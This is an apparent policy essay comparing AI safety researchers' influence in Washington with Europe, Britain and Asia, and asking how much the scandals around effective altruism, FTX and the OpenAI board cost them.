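# The influence of AI safety researchers outside the United States, and what it shows about the cost of effective altruism's bad reputation

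## Effective altruism, its scandals and what influence on policy means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and preventing an AI catastrophe is one of its main causes. Over the past decade, its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety, which studies severe risks from advanced AI and how to reduce them, and its members took many of the jobs in the field. Two scandals, in 2022 and 2023, damaged the movement's reputation, and opponents of AI regulation in Washington now use its name against people who warn about AI. Outside the United States, researchers with the same worries have helped draft European rules, led an international scientific assessment, taken posts inside the British government and set research agendas with institutes in Asia. Comparing their influence abroad with their influence in Washington is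 a rough way to judge how much harm EA's bad reputation has done.

### From charity ratings to AI risk

Effective altruism's founding idea dates from 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries. An AFP explainer traces the idea from there to two organisations. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls that the Oxford students found some charities to be hundreds of times more effective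 than others. If the difference is that large, choosing the right charity matters far more than giving slightly more money.

The method that led effective altruists to work on malaria also led them to AI. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder linked to EA, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, picks causes by three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. In 2015, the risk of an AI catastrophe did very well on the first two. If a grant lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, it would save 800 lives in expectation among the eight billion people alive today. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, also count future generations, so their estimate has no obvious upper limit.

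The weak point is the one-in-ten-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Coefficient Giving (2025) more or less concedes this for catastrophic risks. Using bioterrorism as its example, it says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating there, and that it relies on qualitative comparison and staff judgement. So the part of EA that matters for AI policy relies on judgement much more than the movement's image suggests.

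Two neighbouring groups took up AI risk before effective altruism (EA) did. Rationalism, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had discussed the danger since the 2000s. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, studied threats to human survival and shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA added money on a scale neither group had. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It now claims to have "jumpstarted" the AI safety field from 2015 onwards. A funder has an interest in saying so, but the sums make it believable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI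 safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The next largest donor in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, is Longview Philanthropy, at about $60 million for 2025.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes members of the effective altruism (EA) movement who took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could do both great good and great harm. It cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32, a profile that is easy to caricature. AI is only part of EA, however, and global health has for many years received much more money than AI, according to Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective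 Altruism, in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

### Researchers who came from computer science

Many AI safety researchers did not come to the field through effective altruism (EA), and Yoshua Bengio is the clearest example. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which came out of EA, introduced him on its podcast as the most cited living scientist in any field. Officials can seek his advice without taking a view on EA.

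Bengio describes his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He dates his research career from 1986 and calls most of it purely scientific. His work on AI and society before 2023, including the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, was mainly concerned with discrimination and similar harms. Around 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of machines smarter than people. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. ChatGPT changed his estimate. He first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. By mid-2023 he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence, and had concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI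 agent controllable.

That account does not mention EA, but EA donors had been funding AI safety for years by the time Bengio began to read seriously about it. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, for example, opened in 2016 with a large Open Philanthropy grant. Bengio's career and reasons are independent of the movement, but his reading on AI safety is less so. His case also complicates the comparison with America, because a government that listens to him may be responding to his Turing Award, and might have listened whatever it thought of EA.

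### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the public face of EA. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, a career path the movement recommended. His FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with plans to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, and Fortune (2022) reported that some of this went to groups that promote EA. FTX collapsed in November. On the 10th, the fund's staff resigned in an open letter saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants (Fortune, 2022). A year later, a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy (DW, *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*, 2024). The court sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit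 $11 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*).

A fraud at a crypto exchange hurt the reputation of effective altruism (EA) partly because critics could read it as an application of the movement's doctrine. A man who thinks every dollar he gives away saves lives has an argument for taking dollars that are not his. MacAskill answered that he had argued in his books against doing serious harm for the sake of a greater good. The movement's ties to the exchange were harder to explain away, because MacAskill had advised the Future Fund and resigned with its staff. EA had grown steadily until 2022, and AFP describes it as "badly damaged" afterwards.

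The second blow to EA's reputation began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted him out and then lost their seats had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a British EA charity. Some investors and commentators quickly blamed the movement.

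The evidence for that reading is thin. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, and gave as one example that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. But the episode had damaged EA's reputation before the review was finished. FTX had already made EA look dishonest or gullible, and the board crisis now made it look like a danger to a valuable company, which is the charge that legislators weighing AI rules will hear from the industry.

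### What the bad name should have cost, and where

EA stigma is the loss of standing that a person or proposal suffers because others link it to effective altruism. If this stigma reduced AI safety's influence, the reduction should be smaller where few people knew or cared about the name. Opponents have made the link a standard line of attack in Washington, which can be compared with Brussels, London and the Asian capitals. The opinions that matter here are those of officials, legislators and their advisers. AFP describes EA as little known outside tech and some academic and political circles until the autumn of 2026, so for most of the period the general public had no opinion of it.

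FTX's collapse deprived AI safety groups of grants as well as standing, and a group that loses its grant loses influence even where nobody has heard of Bankman-Fried. Lost funding could therefore explain a decline in influence in 2023, but not one in 2025 or 2026, because Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

Britain set up its AI taskforce in the spring of 2023, after FTX collapsed, and held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, two weeks before the OpenAI board acted. Researchers still got into the British government, which suggests that FTX counted for little there. Because they got in before the board crisis, whether they stayed afterwards is better evidence of that crisis's effect.

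Labels are also an unreliable guide to who is connected to EA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of EA, though people close to him are. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the foundation changed its name because it now works with many donors and people kept confusing it with better-known organisations. Those may be the only reasons, but a foundation that also wanted to distance itself from EA would probably give the same ones.

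### Four measures of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from an invitation to a law, so it helps to split it up.

Researchers have access when a government appoints, hires or consults them. In November 2023 Bengio became chair of what is now the International AI Safety Report. By TIME's count, the project brought together 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

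Under the content test, researchers have influence if what they propose appears in the adopted text or programme. Bengio and his co-authors warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems in a paper posted online in autumn 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. The interim report of May 2024 covered the same concern. This is only modest evidence of influence, because Bengio chaired the report and because describing a danger falls well short of adopting a remedy.

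A text has force if it binds someone, and a programme has force if it comes with money, staff and powers. The safety accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has almost no force. It is voluntary and 308 words long, and in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, calls it "no substitute for hard law". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more force. A Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week's *AI* calls it the best-funded agency of its type in the world, but no British law obliges a company to hand over a model.

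A result is durable if it survives a change of government or a political attack. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump repealed it less than fifteen months later, on the first day of his second term.

A seat on a drafting committee gives safety researchers access, but an enforceable duty also needs content and force. Most of the resistance comes after access is granted, because inviting a professor costs a government little, while a duty costs companies money and they will lobby to narrow it, delay it or make it voluntary. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice combines access with a link to enforceable duties. Safety researchers helped to write it, and although signing it is voluntary, it tells developers how to meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer of general-purpose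 models that breaches those duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If a measure of influence gave a committee seat and a fine equal weight, a country with many panels and no rules could score the same as one that can punish a company.

It is also a mistake to treat a strict law as evidence of safety researchers' influence if they did nothing to shape it, however much they like it. Stigma probably doesn't affect all four equally. It should reduce access, where someone decides whom to invite, and durability, where opponents look for a reason to undo a policy. Force depends heavily on a government's powers. The EU can fine companies across 27 countries and a research institute in Singapore cannot, for reasons unrelated to EA's reputation.

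### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

The last entry is based on Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Union | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | United States | FTX collapses |
| October 2023 | United States | Biden signs his AI executive order |
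| November 2023 | United Kingdom | The government hosts the Bletchley Park summit and launches its AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | International | Bengio becomes chair of the scientific report |
| November 2023 | United States | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| February 2024 | Japan | The government opens an AI safety institute |
| May 2024 | South Korea | Seoul hosts the second AI summit |
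| August 2024 | European Union | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | United States | Trump repeals Biden's order |
| January 2025 | International | The first full International AI Safety Report appears |
| January 2025 | India | The government announces an AI safety institute |
| February 2025 | United Kingdom | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| February 2025 | China | The China AI Safety and Development Association launches |
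| May 2025 | Singapore | Researchers publish the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research |
| July 2025 | European Union | The Commission publishes the general-purpose AI code of practice |
| September 2026 | United States | AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump |
| November 2026 | United States | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

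## How visible the effective altruism link was in each place

The comparison between Washington and other capitals assumes that the EA label mattered less abroad, but little data supports that assumption. The label can also be harmless for different reasons. Officials may never have heard of EA, in which case one widely read article could make the label harmful. Or they may know about EA but have no reason to bring it up, in which case the link would start to hurt only when somebody stood to gain from raising it.

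### Most Americans do not know the name either

The available polls on awareness of EA are American. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that publishes its results on the movement's own online forum, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% of the country's adults would say they had heard of EA. That figure is unreliable, because 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. So the researchers asked people to explain EA in their own words. Between 1% and 2% could at least allude to its core ideas, and about 1% could state one clearly.

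*Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports no dramatic rise in awareness of effective altruism across polls taken before and after FTX's collapse, from May 2022 to October 2023. In October 2023, about 16% of respondents claimed to know the term, about 3% passed a basic check of their knowledge and about 1% passed a stricter one. The pollsters note that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term.

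FTX may have changed opinion among the few people who understood what EA was. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of them felt positive about EA and 20–28% negative. Among those who passed the stricter test of awareness, the average rating of EA was 4.4 for people who had also heard of FTX and 5.6 for people who hadn't. That fits the idea of a stigma, but the people who had heard of FTX probably differ from the rest in other ways too. The groups are also tiny, since 1% of 5,600 people is 56.

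Rethink Priorities also described EA to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. Republicans were less positive than Democrats, but 50% of them still liked it and only 10% disliked it. The hostility in Washington is therefore unlikely to come from ordinary voters, though a poll of the public can't measure what officials and legislators think.

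The American public also knows little about effective altruism (EA), so low public awareness elsewhere can't explain why EA's name does more harm in the United States. A survey of officials, legislators and their staff in several capitals would answer much of the question, but none seems to exist. There also seems to be no public survey for Britain, the EU or any Asian country. Counting mentions of EA in parliamentary records would be an easier substitute, but nobody appears to have published a count. The remaining evidence is journalism: who reported the link, when, and what happened afterwards.

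### Brussels read about the link within weeks of FTX

In late 2022 Politico Europe profiled the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the MIT academic Max Tegmark launched in 2014 to reduce risks that could destroy humanity. Its backers included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform. FLI had opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, as debate on the AI Act began, and it became an effective lobby on the law. Net.hr, a Croatian news site, published a long retelling of the profile, and the Armenian site NEWS.am published one in English.

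In Net.hr's version, FLI had two public relations problems. The first was that Musk, its most famous supporter, had just begun mass layoffs at Twitter, which might put lawmakers off talking to the group. The second was its link to EA, which commentators were blaming for the FTX disaster. Tegmark and Risto Uuk, the policy researcher in the Brussels office, both leaned towards EA. Mark Brakel, the former diplomat who directed FLI's European policy, did not call himself an effective altruist. He said that FLI and EA were separate and that his group worked on present problems, from biased software to autonomous weapons. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had left Google abruptly in 2020, was not persuaded. She thought that money from billionaires should make people suspicious, and that the whole field wanted to turn the conversation towards preventing an AI apocalypse.

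People working on the AI Act could read about both FTX and EA while the text could still be changed. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right member of the European Parliament Axel Voss on the law, told Politico that FLI's staff were "rather pragmatic" and had legal and technical expertise, though they sometimes worried a little too much about technology. Others in Brussels distrusted the group's worldview and feared that it would later steer the debate towards far-fetched scenarios, an objection that did not depend on Bankman-Fried's fraud.

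There is no sign that Politico's article on FLI's funding changed the law or drove FLI's partners away. At least a year after it appeared, when the AI Act reached its final negotiations, FLI signed an open letter with civil liberties groups, a public service union and Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog that exposes corporate lobbying. The letter, which appears in Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*, urged negotiators to resist any suggestion that voluntary codes of conduct were enough for general-purpose AI models.

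A complaint from a critic of FLI supports the same conclusion. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from 14 foundations and supports 30 organisations, many of which work on fundamental rights. In its review of the field, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023), the Fund blamed a "flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism" for helping to drive talk of existential risk. It also warned that, after FLI's open letter that spring, many policymakers would take FLI's position for the "civil society view". The Fund has an interest in making this complaint, because its grantees compete with FLI for officials' attention, and it doesn't say how many officials were confused. Still, seven months after FTX collapsed, the Fund was worried that FLI had too much standing in Brussels.

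The strongest evidence that Brussels knows about EA is much more recent. In March 2026, Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement*, about the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to Bertuzzi (2026), many officials in the office's safety unit have EA links, and a risk agenda centred on catastrophe is gaining influence there. "Many" is imprecise, but according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*, the unit has more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

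Bertuzzi's article has had no known consequences so far. The staffing figures come from a Commission reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the right-wing ECR group, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In Washington, a politician on the right who took an interest in such a unit could have attacked it over its staff's EA links, but Müller's reported question was about expertise. One parliamentary question is weak evidence, and the attack may still come now that the AI Act's main provisions are reaching enforcement. MLex sells news about regulatory risk to businesses, so the people with the most to gain from such an attack have probably read the article.

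### London knew and went ahead

EA is well known in British policy circles. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* notes that the movement developed partly in Oxford. In September 2023, Politico Europe reported on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's turn towards AI safety and the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on his agenda.

A more detailed attack followed in October, aimed at the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that studied risks from the most capable models. The Citizens, a nonprofit that does journalism on democracy, data and disinformation, wrote a briefing on the taskforce's members, and Byline Times published the findings as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The briefing cites a government press release of 18 October and describes the Bletchley Park summit as still to come, so it arrived just before the summit, a bad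 time for the government.

The briefing singled out four men, and only two of them for belonging to EA:

- Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which the government had just brought in as a technical partner. He had argued for EA on its forums and on his own blogs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI while Christiano worked there, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky.
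- David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had received $2.34 million from EA-linked funds, if one adds up the grants that The Citizens list.
- Yoshua Bengio's main offence was Google. His institute in Montreal, Mila, had taken $10 million from the company in three grants since 2016.
- Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owns.

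Some of these claims are weaker than they look. Byline Times writes that Krueger "personally received" the money, while The Citizens say only that he received funding. A research grant usually pays for students and computers, so the wording affects whether he appears to have profited. The claim about Christiano and Karnofsky relies partly on Open Philanthropy's own disclosures, so part of it was already public. Still, the questions about conflicts of interest were fair, and the department responsible for the taskforce did not answer them when Byline Times asked.

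The summit then went ahead, and the government launched its AI Safety Institute the same month. Bengio sat on the new institute's advisory board. After the King's Speech, Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, told a committee of MPs that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The exposé does not seem to have changed any appointment or budget.

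Christiano's case is the oddest because he had the most extensive EA ties of anyone in the British exposé, yet within months the American government hired him as head of AI safety at its own institute. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* then cited his appointment and Bengio's as examples for Brussels to follow, when the AI Office had gone more than 100 days without naming a head for its safety unit. Christiano's ties should have hurt him most in Washington, but in early 2024 they evidently did not keep him out. Whatever effect the EA label had on access in the United States, it did not apply to everyone or from the start.

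The British press did make the kind of accusation that works in Washington. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (December 2023) listed EA among several "fringe ideologies" that billionaires had made respectable, named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz as sources of the money, and concluded that "the weirdos have captured Westminster." There is little sign that any leading politician took up the accusation.

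British politicians have since become fairly relaxed about accepting help from groups that warn of catastrophe. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Baroness Foster thanked the same group in another debate three weeks later (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Neither peer seems to have expected trouble for admitting that an AI safety lobby had helped, but this doesn't directly test EA stigma because they were thanking ControlAI, not EA.

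### The critics in Europe mostly wanted stricter rules

The effective altruism label was known but did little damage, partly because of who was using it. Most of the European critics came from rights groups and public-interest journalism, and they objected to effective altruism because they thought it was too lenient on AI companies.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, makes the fullest case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise the calculations behind longtermism. They argue that because these calculations count unlimited future generations, human rights are always outweighed. They add that the probabilities are expert opinions, since nobody has observed repeated trials of human-level AI, and that the method gives more weight to dangers with short causal chains. For example, they suggest that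 rights violations could weaken democracy, which could then fail to handle a global threat. This route to collapse seems to them about as plausible as one caused by a misaligned machine, but it is much harder to model.

This is a pretty good criticism of one sort of longtermist reasoning. It applies less well to safety researchers who worry about disasters within their own lifetimes and never multiply harms by the number of future people. For EA stigma, though, the critics' own aims matter more. Loi and colleagues ask for fundamental rights impact assessments and checks on corporate power, and they say they take long-term risks seriously. An organisation with those aims has no reason to use EA's name to bring down an AI law, because it would lose the law too.

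The American attack has the opposite aim, to reduce the obligations on AI companies. It depends on a powerful opponent of regulation who finds the name useful. In Britain in late 2023, such a person had little regulation to oppose. Donelan told the same committee that no AI bill was coming in that parliamentary session, so companies had little to gain from discrediting the researchers who might have helped to write one.

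Brussels is harder to explain away because companies there had a law to fight. By Net.hr's account, Google and Microsoft had already lost to FLI's arguments before Politico's profile appeared, so those defeats aren't evidence that the label was harmless. But negotiations on the AI Act continued for about another year, and opponents could now point to FTX. The final law still placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, as FLI had wanted. If the EA label were enough to defeat a proposal wherever opponents had a motive to use it, it should have worked here. The public evidence doesn't show whether the companies never seriously tried to use it or tried and failed to sway officials. FLI's association with Musk, which was at least as awkward as its link to EA, also makes the case harder to interpret.

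The criticism also circulated among a fairly small group of organisations. Loi and colleagues cite the European AI & Society Fund's review, which lists AlgorithmWatch among the anchor organisations of its field. Their detailed example of EA influence comes from Washington, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship had placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. To explain the case to European readers, they asked them to imagine a foundation placing an adviser with a member of the European Parliament. That suggests they had no equally good European example, six months before Bertuzzi wrote about the AI Office.

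### Asia is mostly guesswork

All three exposés concern Brussels or London. There are no polls for Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India or China, so we can only guess how much their officials know about EA. The officials who deal with AI safety are the people in those governments most likely to have heard of it, because they attend the same summits as their British and European colleagues and many of them read the English-language press. Outsiders can't tell whether these officials don't know the name or their politicians just have no use for it, and a lack of evidence in English is a poor guide to what Japanese, Korean or Chinese newspapers have published.

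### The name and the network

EA's name is distinct from its network of donors, grants, jobs, friendships and a shared forum. An opponent can use the name in a speech, but the network can operate in a place where nobody mentions the name.

Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Brussels, told Politico that FLI was separate from EA and worked on present-day problems. But on the EA Forum, where FLI's European staff invited questions from members of the movement, the group said one of its two priorities in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The other was autonomous weapons. Brakel may have been sincere both times, since a group can work on biased software this year because it fears something worse later. But he evidently chose a different emphasis for each audience, as lobbyists do.

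Visibility is hard to use as a measure because groups that expect EA's name to hurt them will stop using it, which makes the link harder to see. Low visibility abroad may therefore be partly a response to stigma. If an organisation can drop the name and keep its donors and staff, the bad reputation does it little harm. Dropping the name seems to work less well in Washington, because opponents trace the network and attach the name themselves.

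Money from the EA network reached researchers outside the United States. According to The Citizens, Krueger had several EA-linked funders: Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in two grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Krueger also helped Mila, Bengio's institute, obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Bengio is therefore independent of EA more in his career and reasoning than in his institute's funding, though Google had given Mila about four times as much.

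A shared interest in AI risk does not establish that an organisation or individual has financial ties to EA. SaferAI in France, the KIRA Center in Germany, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and Concordia AI in China all work on dangers that EA donors care about, but so do many governments. Only grant records can show which of these organisations depend on EA money and how heavily.

The same caution applies to people who appear in more than one place. Bengio, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani all worked on both the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report.

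| Person | Bodies and projects | EA tie that The Citizens reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | UK taskforce and institute, International AI Safety Report, EU code | Open Philanthropy grant to his institute |
| Paul Christiano | UK taskforce, US AI Safety Institute | Open support for EA, past advisory role at Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Privitera | International AI Safety Report, EU code | Outside its investigation |
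| Rishi Bommasani | International AI Safety Report, EU code | Outside its investigation |

Few people know enough about the most capable models to write rules or scientific assessments for them, and governments that want such people will keep approaching the same ones. Serving on both projects is therefore not evidence of an EA tie. But the overlap means that the foreign cases are not independent of each other. Bengio's reputation helped safety researchers get a role in London, in Brussels and on the international report, so these three apparent successes abroad partly share a cause.

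## The United States: how the link was used, and what safety advocates won and lost

In Washington, people with power over AI policy have attacked effective altruism by name, which hardly any leading politician in London or Brussels has done. The attack usually takes four steps:

1. A reporter or an opponent documents that a researcher, a fellowship or a think tank took money from an EA donor.
2. Critics treat the money as evidence of a hidden motive, such as protecting AI companies in which the donor has invested.
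3. Officials and journalists begin to find the recipients awkward to appoint, meet or quote.
4. Opponents attack a proposal through the people behind it and say less about what it would do.

The funding ties are documented, and so are the attacks on proposals, because opponents make them in public. The hidden motive is only an accusation. There is little evidence that anyone lost a job or a meeting over EA, and nobody has shown that a bill failed because of it, so the damage is largely inferred.

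### The fellows on Capitol Hill

The best-documented funding tie is between Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology experts to work temporarily in government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three other senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

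Think tanks received far more money than the fellows. Open Philanthropy gave RAND, one of the largest, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in the spring of 2023. It had already given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and well-known effective altruist, said he had shared a plan for licensing AI developers with about 40 congressional staff. When he emailed the plan to a network of policy groups, he asked them to keep his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was not final.

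David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of Congress's ethics office, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or the AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would lock in the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had links to Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy replied that licensing would cost the richest companies most, and that it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it added that it expected no particular worldview.

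The complaint about conflicts of interest is fair, because a donor with strong views on AI law was paying people who helped write it. The complaint about secrecy is weaker. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for government staff in this way.

The article contains more evidence that safety advocates had access than that they lost it. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and several offices defended their fellows. Two months later, Politico reported in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that effective altruists were dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI, and that some observers considered the movement a cult.

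The critics of 2023 mostly wanted Congress to deal first with biased software, misinformation and privacy, much as the European rights groups did. Their arguments later helped people who wanted hardly any rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the talk of cataclysm bordered on "fearmongering", while Raji worried that incumbents would be protected. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, combining the two charges in a complaint about a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant that companies were frightening officials into writing rules that would suit them. Vice President JD Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might just want to crush their competitors.

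### A research grant, an appointment and a Californian bill

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up the American AI safety institute. NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety, apparently without an open competition. The lawmakers objected to this and complained that researchers in the field tended to cite one another and lacked outside criticism. Press reports named RAND as the likely recipient and mentioned its EA funding. But the lawmakers' stated objections were about procedure and quality, and a committee that oversees science funding might well have raised them about any favoured grantee.

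In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, partly because of his links to EA. This report is the clearest sign that EA ties could make somebody awkward to hire, but the government appointed him the next month.

The fight over California's SB 1047 that summer is a better test of whether opponents could defeat a proposal by attacking the people behind it. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down, and allowed the state to sue those that failed to. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many venture capitalists opposed the bill. They argued that it would drive start-ups out of California, discourage companies from releasing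 models openly and regulate a matter that belonged to the federal government.

Some opponents also attacked the bill's sponsors. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored it, and Politico had reported that the Center itself received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety. Critics treated this financial tie as a motive, saying he would profit from the law, and he gave up his stake. But when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He may have had other, unstated reasons, but the companies' opposition would explain those at least as well as EA's reputation would.

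### Ted Cruz finds other weapons

On 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won his second term, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz never mentions EA, Open Philanthropy or FTX, though he could easily have criticised the Centre for its ties to EA. It began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy had funded it.

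His legal complaint is that the Centre is foreign. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Cruz writes that the Centre's leaders live in Britain, that most of its officers and directors are foreign citizens and that its American branch has only a "virtual office". That week the Centre was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Cruz wrongly calls the British "AI regulator". His legal argument is also a bit muddled. The law, as he quotes it, requires agents to register, but he describes the Centre as an agent's principal and then concludes that the Centre should register.

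Cruz concludes that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it counts unemployment and inequality among the possible risks of AI.

Cruz spends much more of the letter on censorship. He claims that by "safety", people who worry about AI mean disinformation, bias and environmental damage, and that the standards they want would let officials censor what AI systems produce. He names Bengio and quotes his warning about automated fake news, so Bengio's career outside EA did not protect him from attack. Cruz never mentions the danger that most worries EA's donors, that people could lose control of advanced AI.

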